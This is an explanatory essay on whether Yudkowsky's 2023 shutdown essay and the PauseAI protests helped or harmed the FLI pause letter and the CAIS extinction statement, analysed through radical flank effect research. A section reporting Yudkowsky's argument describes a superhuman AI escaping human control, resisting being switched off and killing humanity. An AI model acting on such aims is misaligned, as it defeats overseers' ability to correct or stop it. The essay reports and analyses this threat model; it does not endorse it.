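# Did Yudkowsky's shutdown call and the PauseAI protests of 2023 help or harm more moderate AI warnings?

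## Two milder statements and two more radical calls in 2023

Between March and May 2023, researchers, company executives and activists publicly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger human civilization or even human survival. Two of these warnings were comparatively mild. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the pause letter in March, which asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety, also a non-profit, published the extinction statement on 30 May, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

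Two other calls went further. The first came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that agree with human ones. On 29 March, in the TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he demanded an indefinite worldwide halt, enforced as a last resort by airstrikes on data centers. In April or May, the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a group that held street protests to demand a pause.

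People who worry about AI have disagreed ever since about whether the radicals helped or hurt the moderates. Talk of airstrikes may have made a six-month pause look reasonable, or it may have made anyone who mentioned AI and extinction look like a fanatic. Researchers who study social movements call either influence a radical flank effect.

### Training runs, AGI and extinction risk

All four appeals concerned the building of new AI systems more than the use of existing ones. A company builds a system such as GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, by feeding it enormous amounts of text while a program gradually adjusts the billions of numbers inside it to improve its predictions. This process, called a training run, can last for months. The largest runs need a GPU cluster, which consists of thousands of graphics processing units (chips that perform many calculations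 at once) working together in a data center. In TIME, Yudkowsky called these clusters "the large computer farms where the most powerful AIs are refined".

Only a few companies can afford such clusters, so the training run is an obvious point for a government to intervene. The amount of computation in a run is also a rough measure of how capable the finished system will be. The Future of Life Institute relied on that measure in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), after critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant.

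Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. The institute used the term for systems that compete with the best humans at almost any task. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, the New York Times report on the extinction statement, required only human-level performance or better on a wide variety of tasks. Several leading companies were openly trying to build AGI at the time.

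Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of every human. People who fear it mostly worry that a future AI much more intelligent than humans might pursue its own aims, and that humans would be unable to stop it. Many critics of all these appeals thought biased decisions, false information and lost jobs were more urgent problems.

### The pause letter

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every important developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The institute added that companies could keep using and improving their existing systems, as it was not asking for "a pause on AI development in general".

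The six months were meant to give companies and independent experts enough time to write common safety rules, which outside experts would then audit. The institute also wanted measures that it admitted in its FAQs would take longer, including new regulatory authorities, the tracking of large concentrations of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The dangers listed in the letter ranged from propaganda and the automation of jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might replace us and the "loss of control of our civilization", but the word "extinction" does not appear.

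The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with outside experts, among them Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had helped found the institute, and Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Musk, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, but few people from the leading AI companies did.

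The letter is dated 22 March but became public almost a week later. The institute had embargoed the text, but somebody shared it on social media too early, and pranksters added false names to the list of signers before the institute was ready to check them. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), a forum post reproducing the text, is time-stamped 04:04 on 29 March, which was still the evening of 28 March in California if the forum uses universal time. Newspapers covered the letter within hours. Reuters, in *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023), reported more than 1,000 signers on 29 March. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, gave a slightly higher figure in Fortune at 6:34 that morning, New York time. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signers.

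### The extinction statement

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*. Its full text is 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The statement does not call for a pause or a law, set a deadline, or name who should act.

The omission was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a menu of thirty interventions would have diluted the message, and that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about the exact danger or the remedy. He also believed that many people in the industry shared the fear but voiced it only in private, and he called the statement a "coming-out" for some of them. The center's supporters wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, that they hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window,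 the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming outlandish.

More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of publication. Unlike the pause letter, it was signed by the heads of the three companies with the most to lose from a halt: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI, also signed. The center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and that Meta's leaders had not signed.

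The two texts shared some supporters. Bengio and Emad Mostaque, head of the company Stability AI, signed both, and Hendrycks had defended the pause letter to Reuters in March. Yet the texts were mild in different ways. The pause letter called for a halt, as Yudkowsky's essay did, that would cost companies money and might need the force of law, but it cited a mixed list of dangers. The extinction statement warned of human extinction, as the essay did, but called for no specific measures. A reader put off by the essay could have held either resemblance against the milder text.

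"Moderate" therefore describes the two texts only in comparison with Yudkowsky's, and plenty of people in 2023 thought even a six-month halt drastic. Andrew Ng, a well-known computer scientist and entrepreneur, called it "a terrible idea" in a comment that Kahn added to the Fortune article the same day. Ng argued that the plan could not work unless governments enforced it, and that letting governments halt technologies they did not understand would set an awful precedent. Nine months later, Luke Thorburn and co-authors (2023), in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, recalled "deeply-felt criticism" of the letter from many people who worked on AI policy. No company paused. Ng already considered the letter extreme, and because he judged it before Yudkowsky's essay came out, it is hard to see how the essay could have made the letter seem more moderate to him.

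### The order of events

Sources differ on when PauseAI was founded and when it first protested. PauseAI's *About Us* and Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) both give Utrecht and May 2023 for its founding. But Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, wrote in Politico on 24 May that Meindertsma had launched the group a month earlier, which points to April. PauseAI's history page lists the protest outside Microsoft's Brussels office on 23 May as its first, but a list of past protests that the group kept has earlier entries for London, from 19 May, and San Francisco, on 20 May. The list is probably right, since Volpicelli also mentions protests in both cities.

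| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Date printed on the pause letter |
| 28–29 March | The pause letter reaches online forums and then the news |
| 29 March, 6:01 p.m. New York time | TIME publishes Yudkowsky's essay |
| April or May | Meindertsma founds PauseAI |
| 19–23 May | PauseAI's first protests, in London, San Francisco and Brussels |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
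| 1 November | The British government's AI Safety Summit opens at Bletchley Park, with PauseAI outside |

Yudkowsky's essay appeared about eleven and a half hours after Kahn's article. That leaves one working day, plus a night of forum posts and tweets, as evidence of how the public received the pause letter before he intervened. This was too short for a pollster to draft a question and collect answers, or for a parliament to react. Some readers first heard of the letter and Yudkowsky together, because the popular technology news site Slashdot introduced the petition and Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign it, in the same paragraph of its item *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down*.

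Signature counts don't help much either in judging the essay's effect. The roughly 1,100 names in Kahn's article are about 3.5 percent of the final total, so nearly everyone else signed, or at least appeared on the list, after the essay was out. But a one-day-old letter will collect most of its signatures later anyway, and the institute was checking names during those same days.

PauseAI cannot have influenced the letter's first reception, because it did not yet exist. The letter did influence PauseAI, since Meindertsma's group took its name from it. In the press release for its Brussels protest, PauseAI (2023) cited the letter's more than 27,000 signatures as support for its own call for a government-imposed pause. By then, the letter already had about 85 percent of the signatures now listed on the institute's page.

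The extinction statement appeared eleven days after the first PauseAI protest on the list and one week after the Brussels protest, so reporters and officials could have had the protesters in mind when they read it. It is less clear that many did, since Volpicelli counted five people at the Brussels protest and about 140 members in the group's online chat. Yudkowsky's essay is more likely to have influenced the statement. It had been in circulation for two months, and the signers knew, or could easily have known, that people might associate them with him.

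In those two months, Hinton also left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris, and Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong". A week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international agency for AI, modeled on the one for nuclear energy. If the statement got friendlier press than the letter, any of these events could be the reason, as could the fact that it asked for less.

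### The question as a counterfactual

The radicals' effect on the more moderate warnings is the difference between how seriously people took the pause letter and the extinction statement and how seriously they would have taken them if TIME had turned down Yudkowsky's essay, Meindertsma had kept his day job, and everything else had gone on as before. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case. Knowing whether the radicals helped or harmed also wouldn't settle whether Yudkowsky was right, because an argument can embarrass its allies or make them look sensible whether or not it is sound.

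Given the dates, the essay could have influenced both the letter and the statement, while PauseAI could have influenced only the statement. Some of these influences may have helped and others harmed. A voter who tells a pollster that AI frightens them, an executive who decides to sign and a minister who calls a summit are all taking the warnings seriously, but each may react differently to talk of airstrikes.

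Another complication is that the radical calls were partly replies to the mild one. Yudkowsky's essay opens by quoting the letter's central demand and calls a six-month moratorium "better than no moratorium" before explaining why it would not be enough. A radical reply to the letter may have been likely even without him. If Yudkowsky had stayed silent, somebody else might have published the complaint that six months was too little.

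Readers began debating almost at once whether the essay would help or harm more moderate warnings. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who worry about AI risk write, they did so in a thread with the essay's title, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. One commenter expected the essay to destroy the whole field's credibility and "just alienate people". Another replied that what little evidence existed on extreme talk suggested it might "increase support to more moderate groups". A third doubted that it would do much of either, because so many prominent people, from Hinton to Musk, were now speaking about the risks of AI that the public was less and less likely to lump them all together over one article.

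## What a radical flank effect is

A radical flank effect is a gain or loss that a movement's moderates experience because of its radical flank, the people whose demands or methods are visibly more extreme. The effect is positive if the moderates gain and negative if they lose. Herbert Haines, the American sociologist who coined the term, applied it only to effects on moderate organizations, so even activists whom everybody detests can have a positive effect if their moderate allies benefit.

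### Freeman and the women's movement

Haines built on the work of Jo Freeman, a political scientist and feminist who introduced the phrase "radical flank" in *The Politics of Women's Liberation* (1975). She thought the more revolutionary women's groups had made other feminists look respectable. According to the summary of her book in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015), lesbian and socialist feminists pushed for more than the mainstream was willing to do, which increased the bargaining power of reform organizations such as the National Organization for Women (NOW).

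Three years later, Freeman (1978) wrote in the magazine *Chrysalis* that a movement often benefits from having separate groups, with "pressure coming from one and conciliation from another" and neither answerable for the other's actions. She had seen this at the 1976 Democratic convention, where NOW pressed from outside while women inside the party negotiated with Jimmy Carter's aides. At the Republican convention that summer, NOW left when asked. People there considered it "pinko", and its presence would have tainted the party's own women's task force.

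NOW was thus a respectable reform group next to socialist feminists but an embarrassing radical one next to Republicans. Haines later made this part of the definition, writing in the encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects* that how radical a group is depends on how legitimate the relevant outside audiences find its aims, rhetoric and tactics.

### Haines and the income of civil rights groups

Haines first studied the effect systematically in a 1984 article and then in the book *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* (1988). He argued that white Americans had responded to militant black activists by beginning to support moderates whom they had once considered radical. Many people believed instead that the militants had provoked a white backlash that hurt the moderates.

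Haines tested this by tracking the "exogenous income" of seven organizations from 1952 to 1970, according to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of the book. This was money from outside sources, including individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government. He ranked the organizations from the National Urban League, the most moderate, through the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference to the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and, at the radical end, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). Haines would count it as a positive effect if outsiders gave the moderates more as militancy rose, and as a negative effect if they gave less.

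The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957 on, and the whole movement's income grew dramatically during the 1960s. The income of CORE and SNCC generally fell after 1965, when both had become more militant. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' income.

Morgan's main objection was that 46 percent of the income figures were estimated or missing. Some organizations, including CORE and King's, would not release complete accounts. This is less of a problem than the percentage suggests, because Haines needed to explain the income of the NAACP and similar groups, and their records were better. Morgan also pointed out that the seven organizations do not include the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, whose growing appeal was supposed to have made the moderates more acceptable. This omission also matters less because Haines was trying to explain the moderates'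 income.

A more serious problem is that students founded SNCC only in 1960, so it cannot explain why the moderates' income was already rising in 1957. Donors may also have given more to every group because of the movement's growing fame or police violence against peaceful marchers. The split after 1965 is better evidence for Haines, since general sympathy would not explain why the moderates gained while the radicals lost. Foundations did prefer moderates. For example, Ford Foundation grants in the late 1960s favored established organizations working in education and law, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

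Not all the money moved toward the moderates, however. JTA's *Militant Negro Groups Lose Jewish Support Charged with Anti Semitism*, a summary of a 1966 New York Times survey, lists King's organization alongside CORE and SNCC among the groups losing income from northern liberals. A CORE official had made a violently antisemitic remark that February, and contributions to CORE dropped. King's group may have lost donations because donors associated it with the more militant groups, though northern interest in civil rights was also fading after the major laws of 1964 and 1965.

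Haines used the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act as a second measure. Congress passed them during a racial crisis, when many black Americans seemed to be losing patience with gradual, legal methods, but the laws met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League. To Haines, this meant that officials who had to choose between moderate and radical demands had chosen the moderate ones. But the laws could also have passed because decades of lawsuits and lobbying had finally succeeded, and there is no comparison country without radicals to rule that out.

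The direction of causation can also be unclear. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) note in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that activists may turn to extreme tactics because a moderate group is winning all the attention. The moderates' success would then cause the radicalism, but the historical record would look much the same as if the radicalism had caused the success.

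### Armed flanks in 106 campaigns

Chenoweth and Schock had a different complaint about the research on civil rights. It measured money and attention, but a movement can gain plenty of both and still lose. They therefore studied the outcomes of 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence.

Of the 48 campaigns that coincided with an armed struggle in the same country, 22 (46 percent) succeeded, compared with 35 of the 58 (60 percent) without one. The difference is not statistically significant, with or without controls for factors such as democracy and population, so Chenoweth and Schock concluded that armed flanks have no consistent direct effect. They did find that, with population held constant, campaigns with an armed flank drew about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for the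 others, and that larger campaigns succeeded more often. They warned that the sample was small and that the causation might run the other way, with low turnout encouraging people to take up arms.

Their four case studies suggest why the average is close to zero. Armed groups seem to have hurt the unsuccessful campaigns in Burma in 1988 and South Africa in the 1950s, while they both helped and hurt the campaigns in the Philippines in the 1980s and later in South Africa.

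Nobody in the AI debate of 2023 took up arms, so these numbers are weak evidence about Yudkowsky or PauseAI. Chenoweth and Schock's distinction between three ways of being radical is more useful: in methods, in the amount of change a group wants, and in rhetoric and unwillingness to compromise. Yudkowsky was radical in the change he wanted and in his rhetoric, but his method, an article in a national magazine, was conventional. PauseAI used a more radical method, street protest, for a demand much closer to the pause letter's. Because they were radical in different ways, a finding that applies to one may not apply to the other.

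### How radicals help or hurt moderates

Two of the main explanations are psychological, and Simpson and colleagues tested them against each other in survey experiments. One is the contrast effect, in which people compare the moderates with the radicals, so the moderates look milder than they would alone. For example, a reader might have thought "at least the pause letter doesn't mention airstrikes." The other is assimilation, in which people group the moderates with the radicals and judge them as more extreme. Here a reader might have thought "so that is what these people really want." The same TIME article could have produced both reactions, in which case the overall effect depends on how many readers reacted each way and how much their opinions mattered.

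The other explanation is that radicals cause trouble for the authorities, who then settle with the moderates to end it, even if they like the moderates no better than before. Rowe and Carroll (2014), in *Reform or Radicalism*, quote Haines's description of moderates as specialists in "relatively unthreatening avenues for escape". Companies use such escapes too. When the Rainforest Action Network threatened the office-supply chain Staples with protests over recycled paper, Staples turned to the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund for help.

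This last mechanism probably played little part in 2023. It depends on disruption that is hard to ignore, and neither Yudkowsky's magazine essay nor the five-person protest outside Microsoft's Brussels office stopped anyone from training a model. Yudkowsky wanted governments to bomb data centers if necessary, but he had no way to make a government afraid to refuse. If the radicals helped or harmed the moderates that year, they most likely did so by changing how people saw the moderates.

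### Gupta's game

In a 2002 conference paper, the political scientist Devashree Gupta asked when each kind of effect should occur. She first considered whether the radicals, as well as the moderates, gain or lose, which gives four outcomes. The whole movement grows stronger if both gain and weaker if both lose. She reserved the term "positive radical flank effect" for the case in which the moderates gain and the radicals lose, and "negative" for the reverse.

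Gupta's labels are narrower than Haines's. If Yudkowsky's essay had won supporters for both the pause letter and a permanent halt, that would be a positive effect under Haines's definition, but Gupta would call it a stronger movement.

Gupta then modeled how a movement reaches these outcomes as a game with two moves. The moderates decide whether to distinguish themselves clearly from the radicals, and the authorities decide whether to make concessions. If the authorities refuse, the result depends on whether they are strong enough to sustain the refusal. The table applies her game to hypothetical examples, with the Future of Life Institute as the moderates, Yudkowsky and PauseAI as the radicals, and a government as the authority.

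| Moderates' move | Government's move | Outcome in Gupta's game | Example for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguish themselves | Concedes | Moderates gain, radicals lose | The institute rejects airstrikes, and the government orders safety audits but no indefinite halt |
| Distinguish themselves | Refuses from strength | Both lose | The government ignores the institute and the radicals alike |
| Distinguish themselves | Refuses from weakness | Radicals gain, moderates lose | Disappointed supporters of the letter join PauseAI |
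| Do not | Concedes | Both gain | The government halts large training runs with no end date |
| Do not | Refuses from strength | Both lose | Officials dismiss the letter and the essay together |
| Do not | Refuses from weakness | Both gain | Public pressure forces a halt on an unwilling government |

Suppose that a government makes concessions only when it has to. A strong government will then refuse concessions no matter what the moderates do, and both factions lose. A weak government has good reason to reward moderates who have distanced themselves from the radicals, because refusing them would strengthen the radicals. So on these assumptions, a public break with the radicals wins concessions only from a government that is already under pressure. In the spring of 2023, people who wanted to stop AI were putting little pressure on Western governments, which suggests that the rows where both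 factions lose apply.

The cost of the concession could change that. *Harmony in Discord* (Rooney, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that applies Gupta's theory to the civil rights movement, lists cost as one of five variables. The others are whether the movement is divided, whether outsiders notice, whether the moderates can set themselves apart, and how vulnerable the authorities are. A six-month halt would have been expensive for a government with AI companies to protect. Agreeing with the extinction statement took a minister one sentence in a speech. Even a strong government might make such a small concession, but it might also have done so without any radicals.

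The game also treats the moderates as one player. *Waves of Contention*, a study of the civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements, identifies a separate conservative flank, which helps a movement reach state officials and which moderates connect to the radicals. The company heads who signed the extinction statement fit the description of a conservative flank fairly well, since they could meet the president whether or not the Future of Life Institute had distanced itself from Yudkowsky.

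### Conditions for a positive effect

Researchers have suggested several conditions under which radicals are more likely to help. Clear distance between the factions has the most support. *Are You One of Those Women?* (McCammon, Bergner and Arch, 2015) describes an example from Texas, where organized women campaigning for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment from the late 1950s to the early 1970s also fought among themselves. The conflict helped the moderates by giving them a chance to distance themselves publicly from the radicals and appeal to politicians. According to Gupta, if moderates signal their distance vaguely, opponents can tie them to whatever the radicals do. Moderates may still hesitate to signal it clearly, for fear of losing support for the whole movement.

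The pause letter and the essay were fairly easy to tell apart because the letter asked for a six-month pause and the essay for an indefinite ban. The extinction statement was harder to tell apart from the essay because it named the same danger and made no specific demand.

Existing momentum should also help, because if change looks likely anyway, a government may prefer to pass a mild reform and quiet the radicals. But momentum also makes the effect harder to detect, since the radicals deserve less credit for a reform that was coming anyway. The push for change on AI had plenty of momentum in 2023, mostly from ChatGPT's success and famous scientists' public alarm.

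In a polarized debate, leaders of a strong opposing side can present the radicals as representative of the whole movement. Simpson and colleagues suggest that such a campaign could cancel or even reverse the radicals' benefit to moderates. Critics who thought talk of extinction distracted from present harms could easily have used Yudkowsky's article, which mentioned airstrikes, in this way.

Timing may also matter. Belinda Robnett and Rebecca Trammell argued in 2004 that radicals help while activism is at its peak and the authorities have not yet made concessions, but can damage the moderates' image once the movement declines. The essay and the first PauseAI protests came while public concern about AI was still growing, so their timing was favorable by this account.

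A weak flank could be an advantage too. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference abstract whose examples range from Hamas to New York Radical Women, argues that weak radicals make the center look moderate, while strong ones hurt the movement's credibility and confuse its message. By that standard, PauseAI was an ideal flank. But a flank can also be too weak to matter, because people can't compare moderates with radicals they have never heard of. PauseAI was close to that limit in May 2023, when it was still tiny, but Yudkowsky was well clear of it because he had a page in TIME.

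### Publicity, unpopularity and the Overton window

Radicals often bring attention to a cause, which may benefit moderates. Rowe and Carroll include this among the ways radicals help. But any well-known writer can bring attention, so the benefit may not come from the radicalism itself. Suppose Yudkowsky had used his page in TIME only to endorse the six-month pause. Some people would have learned about the letter from that essay, just as some did from the real one. The effect of his being more radical than the letter is the difference between the two essays' results, which could be negative even if both brought the letter new supporters.

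The radicals' popularity is separate from their effect on moderates. Experiments generally find that violence and property destruction reduce support for the group responsible, but its milder allies can lose or gain support at the same time. If a poll showed that most people reject airstrikes on data centers, we would know that Yudkowsky's proposal was unpopular, but not whether it had reduced support for the pause letter.

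A radical demand can make a moderate proposal look better by contrast without shifting the Overton window, the range of acceptable opinions, though people often explain the radical flank effect as such a shift. A six-month pause may look sensible beside a permanent ban even if the ban remains as unthinkable as before. If the window does shift, people should become more willing to consider several strong measures, perhaps including the ban, and should remain so after they have forgotten who first proposed it. To tell the two effects apart, a pollster would have to ask about both the radical and the moderate demand, before and after the radicals spoke.

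Moderates can also move the Overton window themselves. Supporters of the extinction statement hoped to do that with the signatures of eminent scientists and executives. If talk of extinction became respectable after May 2023, those signatures are at least as plausible a cause as Yudkowsky's article two months earlier.

### Was Yudkowsky a flank of the same movement?

Simpson and colleagues define a radical flank as "a discrete activist group within a larger movement". Yudkowsky in March 2023 does not fit this definition well. He wrote as an individual, had no followers protesting in the streets, and had refused to sign the pause letter. It's also debatable whether a larger movement existed, since the letter's signers had only signed a shared text, which takes a few minutes and commits nobody to anything further.

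The best argument for counting Yudkowsky as part of a radical flank is that he refused to sign the pause letter because it asked for too little. He thought six months were better than nothing but wanted much more, and Freeman's radicals took a similar position toward NOW. Had he refused because he considered AI harmless, he would have been an opponent. A radical flank also doesn't have to belong formally to the moderate campaign. Chenoweth and Schock included armed groups that were separate from the nonviolent campaign, and in 19 of their 48 campaigns with an armed flank, all the armed groups were separate.

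Whether Yudkowsky counts as a radical flank probably depends most on how outsiders saw him. In Gupta's theory, outsiders must see two factions of one movement, or they have nothing to compare. Slashdot covered the letter and Yudkowsky in a single paragraph, so its readers could see that the two were connected but disagreed. It is therefore reasonable to treat him as a flank when considering contrast and assimilation. He fits less well into Gupta's game, where radicals gain when supporters leave the moderates for them, because he was a lone essayist and had no organization for them to join until PauseAI provided one a month or two later.

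### What Haines would have measured in 2023

Haines measured the income of moderate groups and the concessions they won. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are American charities and must file public annual tax returns, so a researcher would have fewer gaps to fill in their income figures than Haines did.

The returns are too coarse to answer this question because they show only one total per year, and the pause letter, the essay, the first protests and the extinction statement all came within about nine weeks. The Center for AI Safety was founded only in 2022, so there is almost no earlier income to compare. Haines, by contrast, had nineteen years of figures for seven organizations. Both AI groups also relied on a few rich donors, and one large gift, perhaps promised long before, could outweigh any change in public mood. Monthly lists of small donations would be more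 informative, especially for the days before and after 29 March, but neither group has published one.

Concessions are easier to list. The pause letter contained several demands besides the pause, and a historian could compare each one with what governments later did, as Haines did with the NAACP's old demands. The extinction statement is harder to score because its only request was that reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a priority. For each concession, the historian would still have to show that officials acted partly because of Yudkowsky or PauseAI, when they had also heard from Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the AI companies.

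## Yudkowsky's demand and the argument behind it

Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter, but he wrote in TIME that he respected everyone who had. He thought the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation" and asking for too little, and he used the rest of the essay to explain what he would have asked for instead.

### Why six months would not be enough

The pause letter warned about AI that could compete with humans. Yudkowsky was more afraid of AI that is smarter than humans, and he thought a laboratory might build one without noticing that it had crossed the line. His argument went roughly like this:

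1. If anyone builds a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. Nobody knows how to make an AI care about living things, so it would most likely want something else and use our atoms for that. Yudkowsky considered this "the obvious thing that would happen" and not some remote chance.
2. Humans would lose the conflict. He compared them to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. The AI could start with nothing but an internet connection, because some laboratories make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email to them, and it could use those proteins to build artificial life.
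3. There is no second try. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one.
4. Safety research is decades behind. AI took more than 60 years to reach its abilities of 2023, and making a superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. OpenAI planned to have a future AI do this research, and DeepMind, according to Yudkowsky, had no plan at all.
5. The companies cannot stop by themselves. He wrote that many of their researchers expect a catastrophe but keep working because others would carry on without them.

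Yudkowsky did not know whether even thirty years would be enough, so he wanted a halt with no end date instead of the six-month pause in the letter. He argued that the halt had to be worldwide because an AI built in one country could kill people in every other, and that it had to include governments and armies because a superhuman AI would obey nobody, including the army that built it.

Yudkowsky gave few reasons why a superhuman AI would want anything that kills us. People who share his fears usually argue that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives an AI a motive to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. A commenter on LessWrong noticed that neither argument appears in the essay and found it hard to blame readers who were unconvinced. Another thought Yudkowsky had left them out to spare TIME's readers the jargon.

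He relied more on emotion, quoting an email from his partner about a little girl who had just lost a tooth. He wrote that people who feared the girl would never grow up were "past the point of playing political chess about a six-month moratorium". That remark makes it unlikely that he took a radical position to make the letter look mild. The day after publication, he told an interviewer that he had long assumed a halt had no popular support, until friends reported that people outside the technology industry were open to one. He still thought governments were very unlikely to agree, but it seemed undignified not to try. "There wasn't a galaxy-brained purpose behind it," he said, though his call could still have helped or harmed the moderates unintentionally.

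### The measures

Yudkowsky wanted governments to:

- end all large training runs and shut down the large GPU clusters;
- limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the limit over the years;
- track every GPU sold;
- immediately make international agreements, so that the forbidden work could not move abroad;
- use military force, if necessary, against a cluster in a country outside the agreement.

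The limit on computing power has to fall because programmers keep finding more efficient training methods. With a fixed limit, AI would still become more capable, only more slowly.

He considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and not on text from the internet. He said in the interview that he hoped such systems might help make humans more intelligent, which he thought was more likely to end well than building a very intelligent machine. But he was willing to drop the exception if it complicated the ban at all.

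The pause letter also called for tracking. Yudkowsky's demand differed mainly in that it had no end date, would close the clusters and allowed the use of force. Closing the clusters would probably also have restricted existing products such as ChatGPT, which the letter did not propose restricting.

### What the airstrike sentence proposes

The essay's most famous words, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", end a longer sentence about a country outside the agreement that, according to intelligence reports, is building a GPU cluster. Yudkowsky wanted the other governments to fear the cluster more than a war with that country. In the next paragraph he added that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs, and that diplomats should openly treat extinction by AI as worse than a full nuclear war.

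He was therefore writing about states using force to protect an agreement that did not exist in March 2023. He did not ask anyone to bomb a data center that spring, and he never asked private citizens to attack one.

The proposal still goes further than some of his defenders admitted. One of them, on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it a treaty "with teeth", but a treaty normally binds only the countries that sign it, and Yudkowsky wanted to bomb countries that had refused. Another reader took "rogue" to mean a reckless company or a terrorist cell, but the essay explicitly places the target in "a country outside the agreement", and even a terrorist's data center would have to be in some country.

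### Yudkowsky's clarifications

Yudkowsky posted two long clarifications on Twitter within two days. In the 30 March post, he answered people who had accused him of calling for violence. He argued that every law ultimately depends on force, since people who defy it go to jail, and police may shoot them if they try to escape. But in ordinary language, he said, "violence" means unlawful force, and he had proposed a law and a treaty. He had mentioned the airstrikes because he thought a writer who proposes a policy should be honest about its downsides, so that opponents can argue that they are too great.

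On 31 March Yudkowsky denied proposing nuclear strikes. He meant that the allies should destroy the data center with conventional weapons even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. Any nuclear attack would come from the other side, and he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He also thought it safer to announce this policy in advance, because countries have ended up in wars by misjudging what others would fight over. He admitted that striking a country that had signed nothing would be "extraordinary", and cited Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

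In response to the clarification, a Russian reader on LessWrong complained that Yudkowsky had used Russia as his example of a country that refuses to join, and suspected a Western bias. The reader asked whether people would also support bombing an American data center if the United States refused. Several others, including an American, answered that they would.

Yudkowsky (2026) returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He recalled that TIME had given him one day to write the essay and that he thought he had worded the airstrike sentence carefully. He had mentioned force explicitly, partly because critics would otherwise have called him naive about enforcement. In a new example, he argued that if North Korea built an unmonitored data center with stolen chips, the United States and China should tell it to shut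 the data center down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons.

He also explained why his argument gives nobody a reason to attack a company or its staff. If one researcher dies or one company fails, others buy the same chips and continue, so only a ban that applies everywhere can help. The force behind a good law is also predictable, and people can avoid it by obeying the law, but they have no such way to avoid a stranger's firebombs.

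Yudkowsky has retracted one statement about nuclear weapons, which he made before the essay. In the *Full Transcript* of his 2023 appearance on the Bankless podcast, he wonders aloud how the world could reach a treaty under which the United States and China "would both use nuclear weapons against Russia" if Russia built too large a cluster. He later wrote that he had been improvising, and a commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* quotes him as saying "I recant and apologize for that phrasing". Critics who accuse him of wanting to use nuclear weapons on data centers are wrong about the essay, but their accusation has some basis in the podcast remark.

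### Does the plan require near-certainty of doom?

Yudkowsky gave no probability of doom in TIME, but one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum put Yudkowsky's estimate above 99 percent. The commenter thought a probability that high would justify greatly increasing the risk of nuclear war, but called the plan "absolutely insane" for people who put the danger below 20 percent, as the commenter did.

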